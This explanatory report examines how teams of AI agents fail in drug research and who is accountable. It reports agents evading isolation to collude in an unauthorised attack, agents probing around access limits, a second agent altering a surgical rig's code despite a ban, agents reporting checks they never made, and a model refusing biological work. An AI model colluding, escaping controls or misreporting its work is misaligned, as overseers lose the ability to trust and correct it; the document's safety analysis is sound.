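In September 2026 the trade publication BioPharma Dive reported on a chemistry agent that made a small mistake during drug research and kept working. According to Mukherjee (2026) in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, the agent had run a routine query about whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. If the next decision relies on a wrong answer, the error can change which tools the agents use and what evidence they receive.

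One agent's mistake can pass through the other agents unnoticed. Chemistry software often writes a molecule as a line of text, and changing one character can turn it into a different molecule. Suppose an agent makes this mistake while checking whether a drug harms the liver. The safety database correctly reports no liver problems for the wrong molecule, a second agent records the drug as safe, and the coordinator orders more work on it. A reviewer that checks only the later steps will find nothing wrong, because the only mistake is in the first step. The mistake is easiest to catch just before the search, when a simple program can compare the molecule the agent is about to look up with the one it was given.

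### Small errors that later steps inherit

Even when agents choose the right sequence of tools, they often pass those tools the wrong molecule and so study the wrong thing. *DrugCoding* (2026) tests a programming agent for drug discovery against three other systems. In cases where the agents had chosen the right tool sequence, the three other systems sent a wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 398 to 494 actions each, compared with 111 for DrugCoding. These counts don't give an error rate, and they come from the developers of DrugCoding, the best-performing system.

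On a second benchmark, DrugCoding failed 8 tasks, compared with 13 for Claude Science and 15 for Rosalind Workbench. The test recorded no crashes or unreadable commands among these failures, so the software gave no warning of them.

Agents don't always trace a visible problem back to its cause. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that predicted the product of a chemical reaction and then tried to look up the product's properties. The prediction was wrong, but the agent kept retrying similar searches instead of reconsidering it. A different kind of agent checked the predicted product first, corrected it, and used only the corrected version afterward. This is a single example from the developers of the second agent, so it is little evidence of which design is better in general. Checking the prediction first would work for either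 design, since a program can require the check before any later step begins.

A missed error does more damage when more work depends on it. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects a form of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease. Every later search for a drug is then scientifically worthless, even if it runs for hours without another mistake. The paper proposes quality checks between stages for this reason. The earlier formula for errors in a chain was based on each step having its own chance of going wrong, but in a case like this, a single error at the start is enough to make the later work useless.

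### Mistakes that look like good science

Many failures would be harder to catch than a miscopied molecule. Human reviewers read 1,834 failed runs from *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse data from early drug research. In most, the agent examined the data and carried out a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71 per cent were in the choice of method or the strictness of a cutoff. In one task, the agent had two sets of measurements from the same experiment and analysed the one that couldn't answer the question.

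These were single agents, but a team that includes one would inherit its conclusions. A reviewer that reads only a summary would probably approve an analysis like this, because the statistics could be correct for the data the agent chose. The reviewer needs the original question and a list of the available data. Having the analysis agent work harder is a less reliable remedy. Gemini 3.5 Flash took the most steps without getting the best results, and some agents found the right answer and then abandoned it.

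Some mistakes are found only when the experiment is run. In October 2026, Molecule.one and Google used the model Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's chemistry platform, Maria, to look for a new reaction that could be useful for making drugs. The AI systems planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists then checked and adjusted the plan. According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, a news report based on Molecule.one's account, the first experiments didn't work as expected because two of the starting materials were incompatible in most of them, which neither the AI systems nor the chemists had noticed.

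One experiment without the problem ingredient succeeded. The chemists and the AI systems used it to plan a new series, in which 37 of 96 attempts produced the compound they wanted. The closed loop corrected an error that the reviewers had missed, but only after many failed experiments. That many failures would be acceptable with cheap chemicals, but much less so with the fibrosis group's tissue from patients.

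An experiment can correct an agent only if its results are real measurements. РБК-Україна's *Фальшиві відкриття вчених* reports that Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Université Grenoble Alpes, makes this distinction. If an AI system picks a useless molecule from thousands of candidates, a laboratory test will reject it, and the researchers lose only time. But if the system fills gaps in the measurements with data it has generated, it can strengthen a weak signal or hide a real one, and the final report may show no trace of the change. A provenance record should mark every generated value so that an analysis agent doesn't treat it as a measurement.

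The A-Lab's corrected 2023 paper is a comparable case from materials science. The outside researchers who prompted the correction had questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Scientific American reports that the lab's robots now stop and alert a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills. A wrong interpretation causes no mechanical fault, so the laboratory could run perfectly while its account of what it had made was wrong. People outside the project had to point out the error.

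### The MAST study

The best-known attempt to classify failures in teams of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. They collected *traces*, the full logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven widely used multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. Six experts helped label the failures, and the researchers revised their definitions until different people labelled the same trace in nearly the same way. The final taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then had a language model apply the labels to more traces than people could read.

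They measured agreement between the experts with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*a* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *a* is the share of labels on which two people agree and *r* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Their value was 0.88. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this means that the experts agreed 94 per cent of the time. That is high, but it shows only that people applied the definitions consistently. It doesn't show that the labels identify the real causes.

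The 14 kinds of failure form three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives their shares of all the failures observed:

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the instructions for the task (11.8%); not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking about an unclear instruction (6.8%) | 32.3% |
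| Weak verification | Approving a wrong result (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

The table doesn't show how often teams fail. A team that failed at one task in 1,000 could have the same shares as one that failed at every other task. The group names are also only a rough guide to the remedy. MAST classifies an agent's failure to follow instructions as a system design problem, but a better model might follow the same instructions without any redesign.

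The figures in the last row are the most useful for a research group. Reviewers that approved wrong results caused slightly more failures than missing or incomplete checks did. Adding a reviewer would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a poor reviewer would replace a missing or incomplete check with a mistaken approval.

The percentages describe systems from 2025 or earlier, and later work has mostly used the categories without updating the numbers. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies these categories to newer teams that learn how to organise themselves. It notes that a failure can begin before the agents start work and spread through later interactions. For example, the effect of a badly written role for the fibrosis group's reviewer might show up only at the end, when the reviewer approves a false claim about P. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* finds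 that verification failures were strongly associated with unsuccessful tasks in its own runs too.

### Newer models that work for different organisations

In a larger study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues examined agents that act for different people or organisations and can't see one another's files. They analysed more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. None of the scenarios was biomedical, but the arrangement resembles a fibrosis project in which a university, a company and a contract laboratory each run their own agents.

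In the study, agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but none ever reopened a document or repeated a search on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. One leading agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading text that another agent had quoted to it, without visiting any of the four. In the fibrosis project, if the literature agent reported a mouse study as a human one, a team like this would not catch the error.

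Verification did happen when the software required it, for example when a program compared two sets of results and rejected a mismatch. This supports the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to make some checks compulsory. A university that wants the contractor's images compared with its reported measurements should build that comparison into the hand-off rather than expect an agent to make it unprompted.

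The agents were also poor at finding out what the others knew. Whether they contacted another agent depended mostly on whether the instructions named the missing document and who had it. Without those details, agents often worked around the gap, even though they had a directory of other agents to ask. Some then reported that a document hadn't been provided when another agent had it. Similarly, a biomedical team's report of "no evidence of heart damage" could mean that nobody had asked the agent with the heart data.

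Agents often failed to act on problems they found. In one software scenario, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The security agent's review was correct but had no effect because the agent lacked the authority to stop the release. A reviewer of experiments needs permission to hold an order, or at least to send it for approval.

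The final result didn't always reveal such failures. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. A laboratory could deliver a correct measurement after its agent had sent patient details to the wrong company, so the group has to check its agent's messages as well as the measurement.

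Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI agents to label much of this material, and people checked the most important labels. They also tested each developer's models in software suited to those models, so they couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the software's. They therefore make claims about which failures occur, not about how often each system produces them.

### Agents that give way to one another

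Discussion between AI agents can spread a mistake as well as correct one. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent said it had no web access because its usual browser was switched off, although it could have retrieved pages by typing commands. They found that the whole team can come to accept a false report like this, so that no agent tries again.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways in which teams went wrong when they had to estimate probabilities:

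- In a team whose members criticised one another's answers, the majority talked a minority out of a correct view.
- In a fixed sequence, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.
- In a team that had to reach agreement, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

The last of these can discard evidence, even though it can sound like a sensible compromise. Suppose two agents put the chance that P drives fibrosis at 20 per cent, and a third puts it at 90 per cent because it alone has read a decisive study. Settling at 55 per cent would discard most of what the third agent knows. It would be better for the other two to read the study.

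Each of these examples comes from a single question, so they show that agents can give way to one another but not how often. The paper suggests that open discussion among agents tends to suppress disagreement, while having them work in a strict sequence tends to leave evidence unchecked. A research group could make suppressed disagreement less likely by having each agent record its estimate and reasons before it sees anyone else's. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also recommends preserving disagreements, so that a person can see that one agent objected even if the team later agreed.

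### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Agents can reach the same wrong answer without any discussion if their errors are correlated. For their 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues measured how common such errors are across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

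Suppose a worker and a reviewer each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the reviewer passes only answers that match its own. If each fails on a random set of questions, both will be wrong on about 40. If they picked at random among three wrong answers to each question, they would give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40. At the measured rate of 60 per cent, they would give the same wrong answer on 24, so nearly twice as many errors would get past the reviewer. The real number would probably be higher still, because both models would tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

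A reviewer built on the same model as the worker is therefore useful mainly for catching slips, such as a miscopied molecule or a missing step, and much less useful for catching false beliefs the two share. Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, but less than one might expect, and the benefit may shrink as the leading models become more accurate. A mixed team can also do worse than its best member, as some of Yubin Kim and colleagues' web-search teams did.

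Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the instrument documentation that AutoDNA checked its code against, probably helps more than using a reviewer from a different developer. For a claim about P, the fibrosis group could give its reviewer the raw images and original papers, but withhold the worker's conclusion until the reviewer has reached its own.

### Collusion and the July 2026 attack

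Agents may also deliberately cooperate to deceive, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the market scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, buyer agents colluded only when their instructions encouraged it. Even then, some models consistently refused, while others colluded in almost every market. The choice of model mattered more than the details of the market, so agents running the same model could all collude or all refuse.

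METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that several hundred OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another in July and joined in an unauthorised attack.

This counts against part of Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile. He expected collusion to be harder among many agents, but here large numbers weren't enough to prevent it. He also relied on agents knowing little about one another, which a developer can't count on if supposedly isolated agents find a way to communicate. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a milder version of this when agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around the limits on their access. A group that hides information from its reviewer should therefore test whether the reviewer, or the agent it reviews, can get around the barrier.

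The incident is weaker evidence against the rest of his proposal, which also requires differences in training and opposed objectives. The agents involved came from one developer and worked on the same kind of task, so they probably had a lot in common. They also weren't doing biomedical research, and joining an attack differs from concealing a colleague's bad experiment as a reviewer. But some research systems already use many similar agents, such as the more than 37,000 that annotated trials for the Virtual Biotech. Those agents had a narrow task and little reason to cooperate, so the incident doesn't show that they would misbehave, but it does mean that their number alone offers little protection.

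### Failures that nobody counts

Most failures are probably never published. A company has little reason to announce that its agents spent a month on the wrong molecule, and it may not know that they did. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by specialists from organisations including Bayer, Microsoft and Bloomberg, lists invented facts, deadlocks, gradual drift and spreading errors among the problems of systems in use. It also cites more than 750 agent-based applications in Moderna's research and development. It doesn't give failure rates, which can't be calculated from a list of failures without the number of successful runs.

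Benchmarks give failure rates, but for tasks with known answers, where failures are easiest to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns against treating an automatic failure label as a full explanation, because several causes often act together. For example, if a literature agent misreads a study and a reviewer fails to open it, calling the result a reading error or a review error is partly a choice.

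A research group can estimate how many errors it has missed by having two reviewers check the same work separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The method assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. If both use the same model, their lists will probably overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. If both found the same 20 errors, the estimated number remaining would be zero, no matter how many they had both missed.

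## Rules and records that determine who is accountable

An undetected error becomes harder to deal with once somebody has acted on it. Suppose the fibrosis group's agents recommend too high a dose of a drug that blocks P, and volunteers in a trial fall ill. Investigators have to establish what caused the error, and somebody has to explain it to the volunteers and the regulator. A court may have to decide who is liable. If the trial had gone well, the people and companies involved would have argued about who deserved the credit.

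All four answers can be different. A contractor's software might have caused the error, while the doctor in charge has to explain it and the sponsor (the organisation that set up the trial) has to compensate the volunteers. The credit for a success might belong to a biologist who first suspected P years earlier.

### Why several suppliers make it harder

The cause of an error is hardest to find when it lies in a hand-off between two suppliers whose software each works as intended. An error as small as the one BioPharma Dive described could pass through three companies' systems before anyone noticed. By then, the developer of a hosted model may have updated it, so that repeating the same request gives a different answer.

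The doctor who has to explain the decision may never have seen the contractor's instructions to its agents, and the model's developer probably knows nothing about the trial. An injured volunteer has no contract with most of the suppliers, and the suppliers' contracts with one another may cap what each will pay. After a success, by contrast, every supplier has a reason to claim credit by calling its own part decisive.

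The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will make claims somewhat easier. It treats software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court orders it to, its product is presumed defective unless the company proves otherwise. A supplier could therefore lose a case because its records are missing. It is still unknown how courts will apply these rules to a research agent's advice.

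### What the current rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars AI tools from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors are responsible for everything they submit, and journals may treat undisclosed use of AI as misconduct. Authors also can't cite AI-generated material as a primary source, so the fibrosis group would have to cite the mouse studies rather than its literature agent's summary of them.

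ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. That is enough when a chatbot edited the English, but for a team of agents, a list of tools would not show which agent chose the samples and which one checked the choice.

Drug regulators start from the evidence a company submits. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft and isn't binding. Its central idea is *credibility*, or how far anyone can trust a model's output for one particular use. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) describes a process of seven steps:

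1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and how people will use its output.
3. Assess the risk, from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

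If a model alone set the starting dose for volunteers, its influence and the possible harm would both be high, and the FDA would expect strong evidence. But the guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, as Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. It therefore wouldn't apply to the search that led the group to P, even though a mistake in that search could affect the trial.

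In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks companies to document where data came from, how they processed it and what analytical decisions they made, in a form that others can trace and verify. It also asks them to test the "complete system including human-AI interactions". Testing the whole system suits a team of agents better than the FDA's draft does, because five agents can each pass their own test and still lose a unit of measurement when they pass data to one another. However, according to *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (Bleifer, 2026), the principles are not formal guidance. They also don't name anyone who must answer for a failure.

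The European Commission's July 2025 draft of Annex 22 is stricter but covers only the manufacture of medicines. For tasks that could directly affect patients or product quality, it would allow only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes language models. Staff could still use language models for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking the output. If a manufacturer relies on this check instead of thorough testing, it should monitor the person's performance, as it would for any other manual job.

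The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that the university built for its fibrosis project would probably qualify. A general model such as Claude wouldn't, because its developer sells it for many other purposes, so the developer keeps its own duties under the Act. The exemption makes a limited difference, since most uses of AI in developing and making medicines fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements anyway, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system needs written agreements with the suppliers of its parts about the information and technical access they will give.

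Committees oversee much of the physical work, and they generally approve both the plan and the people who will carry it out. In the United States, an animal care and use committee reviews proposed experiments, inspects the facilities twice a year and can suspend a study. It must also make sure that the staff performing each procedure are properly trained. A biosafety committee reviews work with engineered genetic material, and the lead researcher is responsible for following the safety rules. An ethics committee weighs the risks of a clinical trial and checks what volunteers will be told before they consent. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, revised in 2025, the doctor who runs a trial remains responsible for the tasks she delegates. The sponsor likewise remains responsible for work it contracts out, and must oversee important work that its contractors subcontract.

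| Rule | Who is responsible | Several AI systems acting together |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations | The human authors | No mention, beyond disclosure of tools |
| FDA draft on credibility | The company that submits the evidence | Built around one model in one use |
| FDA and EMA principles | No particular person or body | Tests of the complete system, with no mention of several agents |
| EU draft Annex 22 | The manufacturer and its qualified staff | Tests of each model for its intended use |
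| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems, outside the research exemption | Agreements with suppliers of parts, for high-risk systems |
| Animal and biosafety committees | The lead researcher and the institution | No mention |
| Good clinical practice | The sponsor and the doctor who runs the trial | Chains of contractors, but not of AI agents |

None of these rules lets a person pass responsibility to an AI system. They mostly determine who is accountable for an error, and that person then has to find out which agent made it.

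### How one request passes through the safeguards

Suppose the design agent is about to order imaging of some of the group's lung tissue from a contract laboratory. It first needs its own identity, with a separate login, an expiry date and a named person responsible for the agent. If all the university's agents share one account, the laboratory's log will show only that the university placed an order.

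The ordering software then checks the agent's permissions. The design agent might be allowed to read results and draft orders but not to release tissue or change its own limits. These permissions have to be set in software that the agent can't edit, because an instruction such as "don't order without approval" works only if the agent obeys it.

An agent's budget needs a weekly limit as well as a limit per order, because an agent limited to 500 per order could split a purchase of 2,000 into four. The group also needs a weekly limit, or nine agents that each spend 500 could together spend 4,500 on the same idea. Spending limits are crude, since a cheap order can still destroy the last sample from a patient, but they cap the cost of unforeseen mistakes.

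An independent reviewer now receives the original question, the plan and a list of the tissue in stock. It works from its own account and can put the order on hold. If it objects, its objection goes with the plan to the person at the approval point, so the coordinator can't leave the objection out of a summary.

The person approves one exact version of the plan. If the agent later changes the number of samples, the approval lapses and the agent needs a new one. Drexler wanted strong human control over money, experiments on living things and clinical use. Approval points make sense in these areas because mistakes there are expensive or irreversible.

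Some commercial products already include parts of this. R&D World reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist agents for individual tasks and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. According to Anthropic, the tool asks before using new computing resources and lets the user review or revoke its decisions. These controls are useful within one laboratory, but they can't restrict what a contractor's agents do next.

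The software that carries out each step should write the provenance record, so that the record doesn't depend on an agent's own account of what it did. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, has a simple structure that links things, such as datasets, to activities, such as analyses, and to the people, organisations or software that carried them out. It can also record that one party acted on another's behalf, which would let an investigator trace a job from the laboratory's robot back to the person at the university who started the project. Each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one.

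AutoDNA's logs of instrument operations would fit into such a record. An agent's explanation of its choices is weaker evidence than these logs or a list of the files it opened, because a language model can give a reason that had little to do with its answer.

Contracts have to extend these requirements to other organisations. The university might require the laboratory to keep its logs for 15 years, give notice before it changes a model, allow an audit and name the person who handles complaints. The contract should also specify who checks units and who pays if nobody checks them. To prevent gaps in clinical trials, US rules already let a sponsor transfer its duties to a contract research organisation only in writing, and any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor.

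### Tracing a wrong dose

Suppose an earlier trial found that 70 mg a week (10 mg a day) of a similar drug was safe. The fibrosis group's plan recommends 70 mg a day, seven times that dose. A doctor approves it, and two volunteers fall ill before a pharmacist questions the figure. The investigators work backwards from the recommendation through five roles.

| Role | With a provenance record | Without one |
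|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Its summary links to version 3 of the trial plan | A one-page summary recommends 70 mg a day |
| Reviewer agent | It checked the arithmetic but never opened the earlier trial | The plan carries the word "reviewed" |
| Design agent | It copied 70 mg from the modelling service's report | Nobody knows where the figure came from |
| Modelling service | It received "70 mg" in a field meant for a daily dose | The company demonstrates that its service handles daily doses correctly |
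| Literature agent | It noted "70 mg a week" but passed on only "70 mg" | The developer has replaced the model, and the new one reads the trial correctly |

With the record, the investigators might finish in an afternoon. The literature agent dropped two words, the modelling service's form accepted a dose with no unit of time, and the reviewer agent looked in the wrong place. All three faults contributed, and each has an obvious remedy. The investigators can also search for every other plan that used the same figure, which may protect more people than explaining the error does.

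The doctor and the sponsor still have to explain the error, and they are now able to. Liability depends partly on the contract. If the modelling company had promised to reject doses without a unit of time, the sponsor could try to recover some of the compensation from the company. The pharmacist should get credit for stopping the trial, and the log of her query shows that she did.

Without the record, every supplier can show that its own part works, and the doctor's name is the only one left on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over. The doctor did make a mistake by approving a dose without asking where it came from, but punishing her would leave the faulty form in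 use for the next trial.

### An injection into a live mouse's brain

In autumn 2026 the San Francisco company Exin Therapeutics reported that an AI agent had chosen one of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy and injected it into the animal's brain. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also chose the target and controlled a motorised surgical rig. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, a veterinarian oversaw the operation, approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors. A human surgeon opened the skull. The agent had no permission to change the rig's code.

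These safeguards resemble the ones the fibrosis group would need, and at least one worked. After a disconnection, the agent calculated a target beyond the rig's range. The rig's safety checks blocked the movement, and the agent declined to continue. It declined again after the team reset the starting point. People had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, so the controller was using the wrong position.

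Reports differ on who then corrected the code. NDTV says the team changed it manually. Últimas Noticias' *Una inteligencia artificial eligió la terapia y operó el cerebro* reports that, according to *Wired*, another AI agent changed it without knowing that surgery was in progress. The Israeli news site Ynet adds that this agent used Claude Opus 5. A published log would show which account is correct.

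If *Wired* is right, the ban stopped the agent that had information about the mouse from making the change, but another agent made it without that information. Each agent stayed within its permissions, but their combined actions defeated the purpose of the ban. The restriction should have applied to the rig, so that during live surgery no person or agent could change its code without the veterinarian's agreement.

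The company had also tried other models. Opus 5.5 refused because it identified the work as a biological experiment. Opus 5 completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but wouldn't operate on a live animal. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* quotes its reason, which was that its output had already been cut off while it was planning the surgery and the same might happen with a needle in the brain. Sonnet 5 agreed to do the work.

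Sonnet 5 may not have had that problem, in which case changing models was reasonable. But a model's refusal can't serve as an approval point if the people who want to go ahead can choose another model. Someone with no stake in the project should hear about the refusal and judge whether its reason still applies. US rules on animal research require trained and qualified staff, but they don't cover how a committee should judge an AI agent's competence or whether a change of model needs fresh approval. Some laboratories don't need a committee under federal law, because the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research and the Public Health Service's policy applies only to institutions that receive its money.

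The operation lasted about an hour, compared with the usual 45 minutes or so. The newspaper Felesteen attributes the delay to waiting for approvals, while Últimas Noticias attributes it to the fault. Either way, about 15 extra minutes seems acceptable for safeguards that make it possible to stop the operation.

Gabriel Ocana-Santero, Exin's chief executive, credits the agent with the main decision because nobody told it which therapy to use or where to inject the therapy, though people chose the 19 candidates. The mouse is recovering, but the company has reported on only one animal and doesn't yet know whether the therapy reduced its seizures, so it is too early to say whether the agent chose well.

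### Credit for the enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which announced an enzyme system found by the company's agents, described the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system attracts attention because it may be related to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes.

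Anthropic's scientists asked the agents for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for them and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA next to one of the genes and sent a report to the scientists, who tested the finding.

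Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, says his unpublished research describes the same genes in the same viruses. He had used Claude heavily while writing his doctoral thesis. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) quotes him as saying that extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages.

He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and he says he couldn't prove it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that information about his research may have reached the model through training, or that people may have supplied more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested. He considers human direction more likely. The two groups may also have reached the same result independently, which happens often in science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's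 chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Outside scientists disagree about how much the agents contributed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents' ability to judge for themselves what was interesting was a real change. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points to the people behind the search. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

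Both could be right, because an agent can make a good choice within a search that experts have set up well. A detailed record would let readers judge the agent's choice and the experts' setup separately. It would include the exact instructions, the origin of the dataset, the candidates the agents rejected and every point where a scientist intervened.

The suspicion about training needs different evidence. Mestre can use dated drafts to prove when he made his findings, and a log of his account could show which files Claude opened, but neither would establish whether any of this material entered a training dataset. Only Anthropic could check that, and it is also one of the parties claiming credit. An outside examiner with confidential access to both sides' records could give a more convincing answer than either side.

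ICMJE's rules help only a little here. They make Anthropic's human authors responsible for citing their sources, including any that an AI tool used without attribution, but the authors can't cite unpublished work they don't know exists. Under the rules, editors and reviewers also shouldn't upload manuscripts without the authors' permission to AI systems that can't assure confidentiality. A scientist who uploads her own draft has to rely on her agreement with the AI company, so a university should read the terms on training and storage before it connects an agent to a shared drive.

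The argument over credit may also be premature while the enzymes' function is unknown. Sudre says most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, so whoever works out what the enzymes do could end up with more credit than either group.

### Approval at machine speed

Most of these safeguards depend on a person reading a plan and deciding whether to stop it. Gwern expected this control to erode under pressure, and automated laboratories could create a lot of it. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. Spending one second on each, which is too short to judge an experiment, would take about 611 hours, or the full working week of about 15 people.

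Smaller numbers can cause the same problem. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes to check a plan carefully can get through 18 in a six-hour day. If the agents submit 60 that day, she has six minutes for each, and she will probably start approving the ones that look familiar.

People also tend to defer to automated advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they thought was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. These were specialists doing their usual work with the image in front of them. A doctor who approves an agent's plan from a summary has less information, though she might also be more suspicious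 of the plan than of a rating on a scan.

As AI agents become more reliable, the people who check their plans may get out of the habit of finding errors and miss more of those that remain. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

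One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Software can check routine plans against fixed rules, as it did for GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo, while people examine decisions that nobody can reverse and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a reviewer samples 10 per cent of routine plans and notices a certain fault in 80 per cent of the plans that contain it. If the fault appears in 30 plans, the chance that she catches it at least once is

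1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)³⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If it appears only once, the chance of catching it is 8 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for finding errors an agent repeats, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous order. Orders that would use a patient's last sample or give a volunteer the first dose still need a full review.

The approver can also write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of design in 2021 and found that it made people less likely to accept wrong advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a busy laboratory would be tempted to switch them off.

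Because real threats are rare, airports insert fake ones into baggage scans. A research group could similarly plant flawed plans to check for the erosion Gwern predicted, which would also give its approvers more practice at finding faults. The group would need to make sure that no planted plan could reach the robots. The Commission's draft Annex 22 includes a related request that manufacturers monitor the people who check a model's output.

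Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, he argued that people often can't do the oversight that policies assign to them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He wants institutions to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. For the fibrosis group, this would mean testing its approvers on planted faults before allowing the agents to order anything irreversible. If the approvers missed too many, the group would have to slow the agents down or withdraw their permission to place such orders.

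The record should include how long each approval took, which files the approver opened and how often they refused. If a doctor accepted 200 plans in a row after about ten seconds each, her signature is poor evidence that anyone reviewed them. Investigators would then have good reason to question whoever gave her so many to approve.
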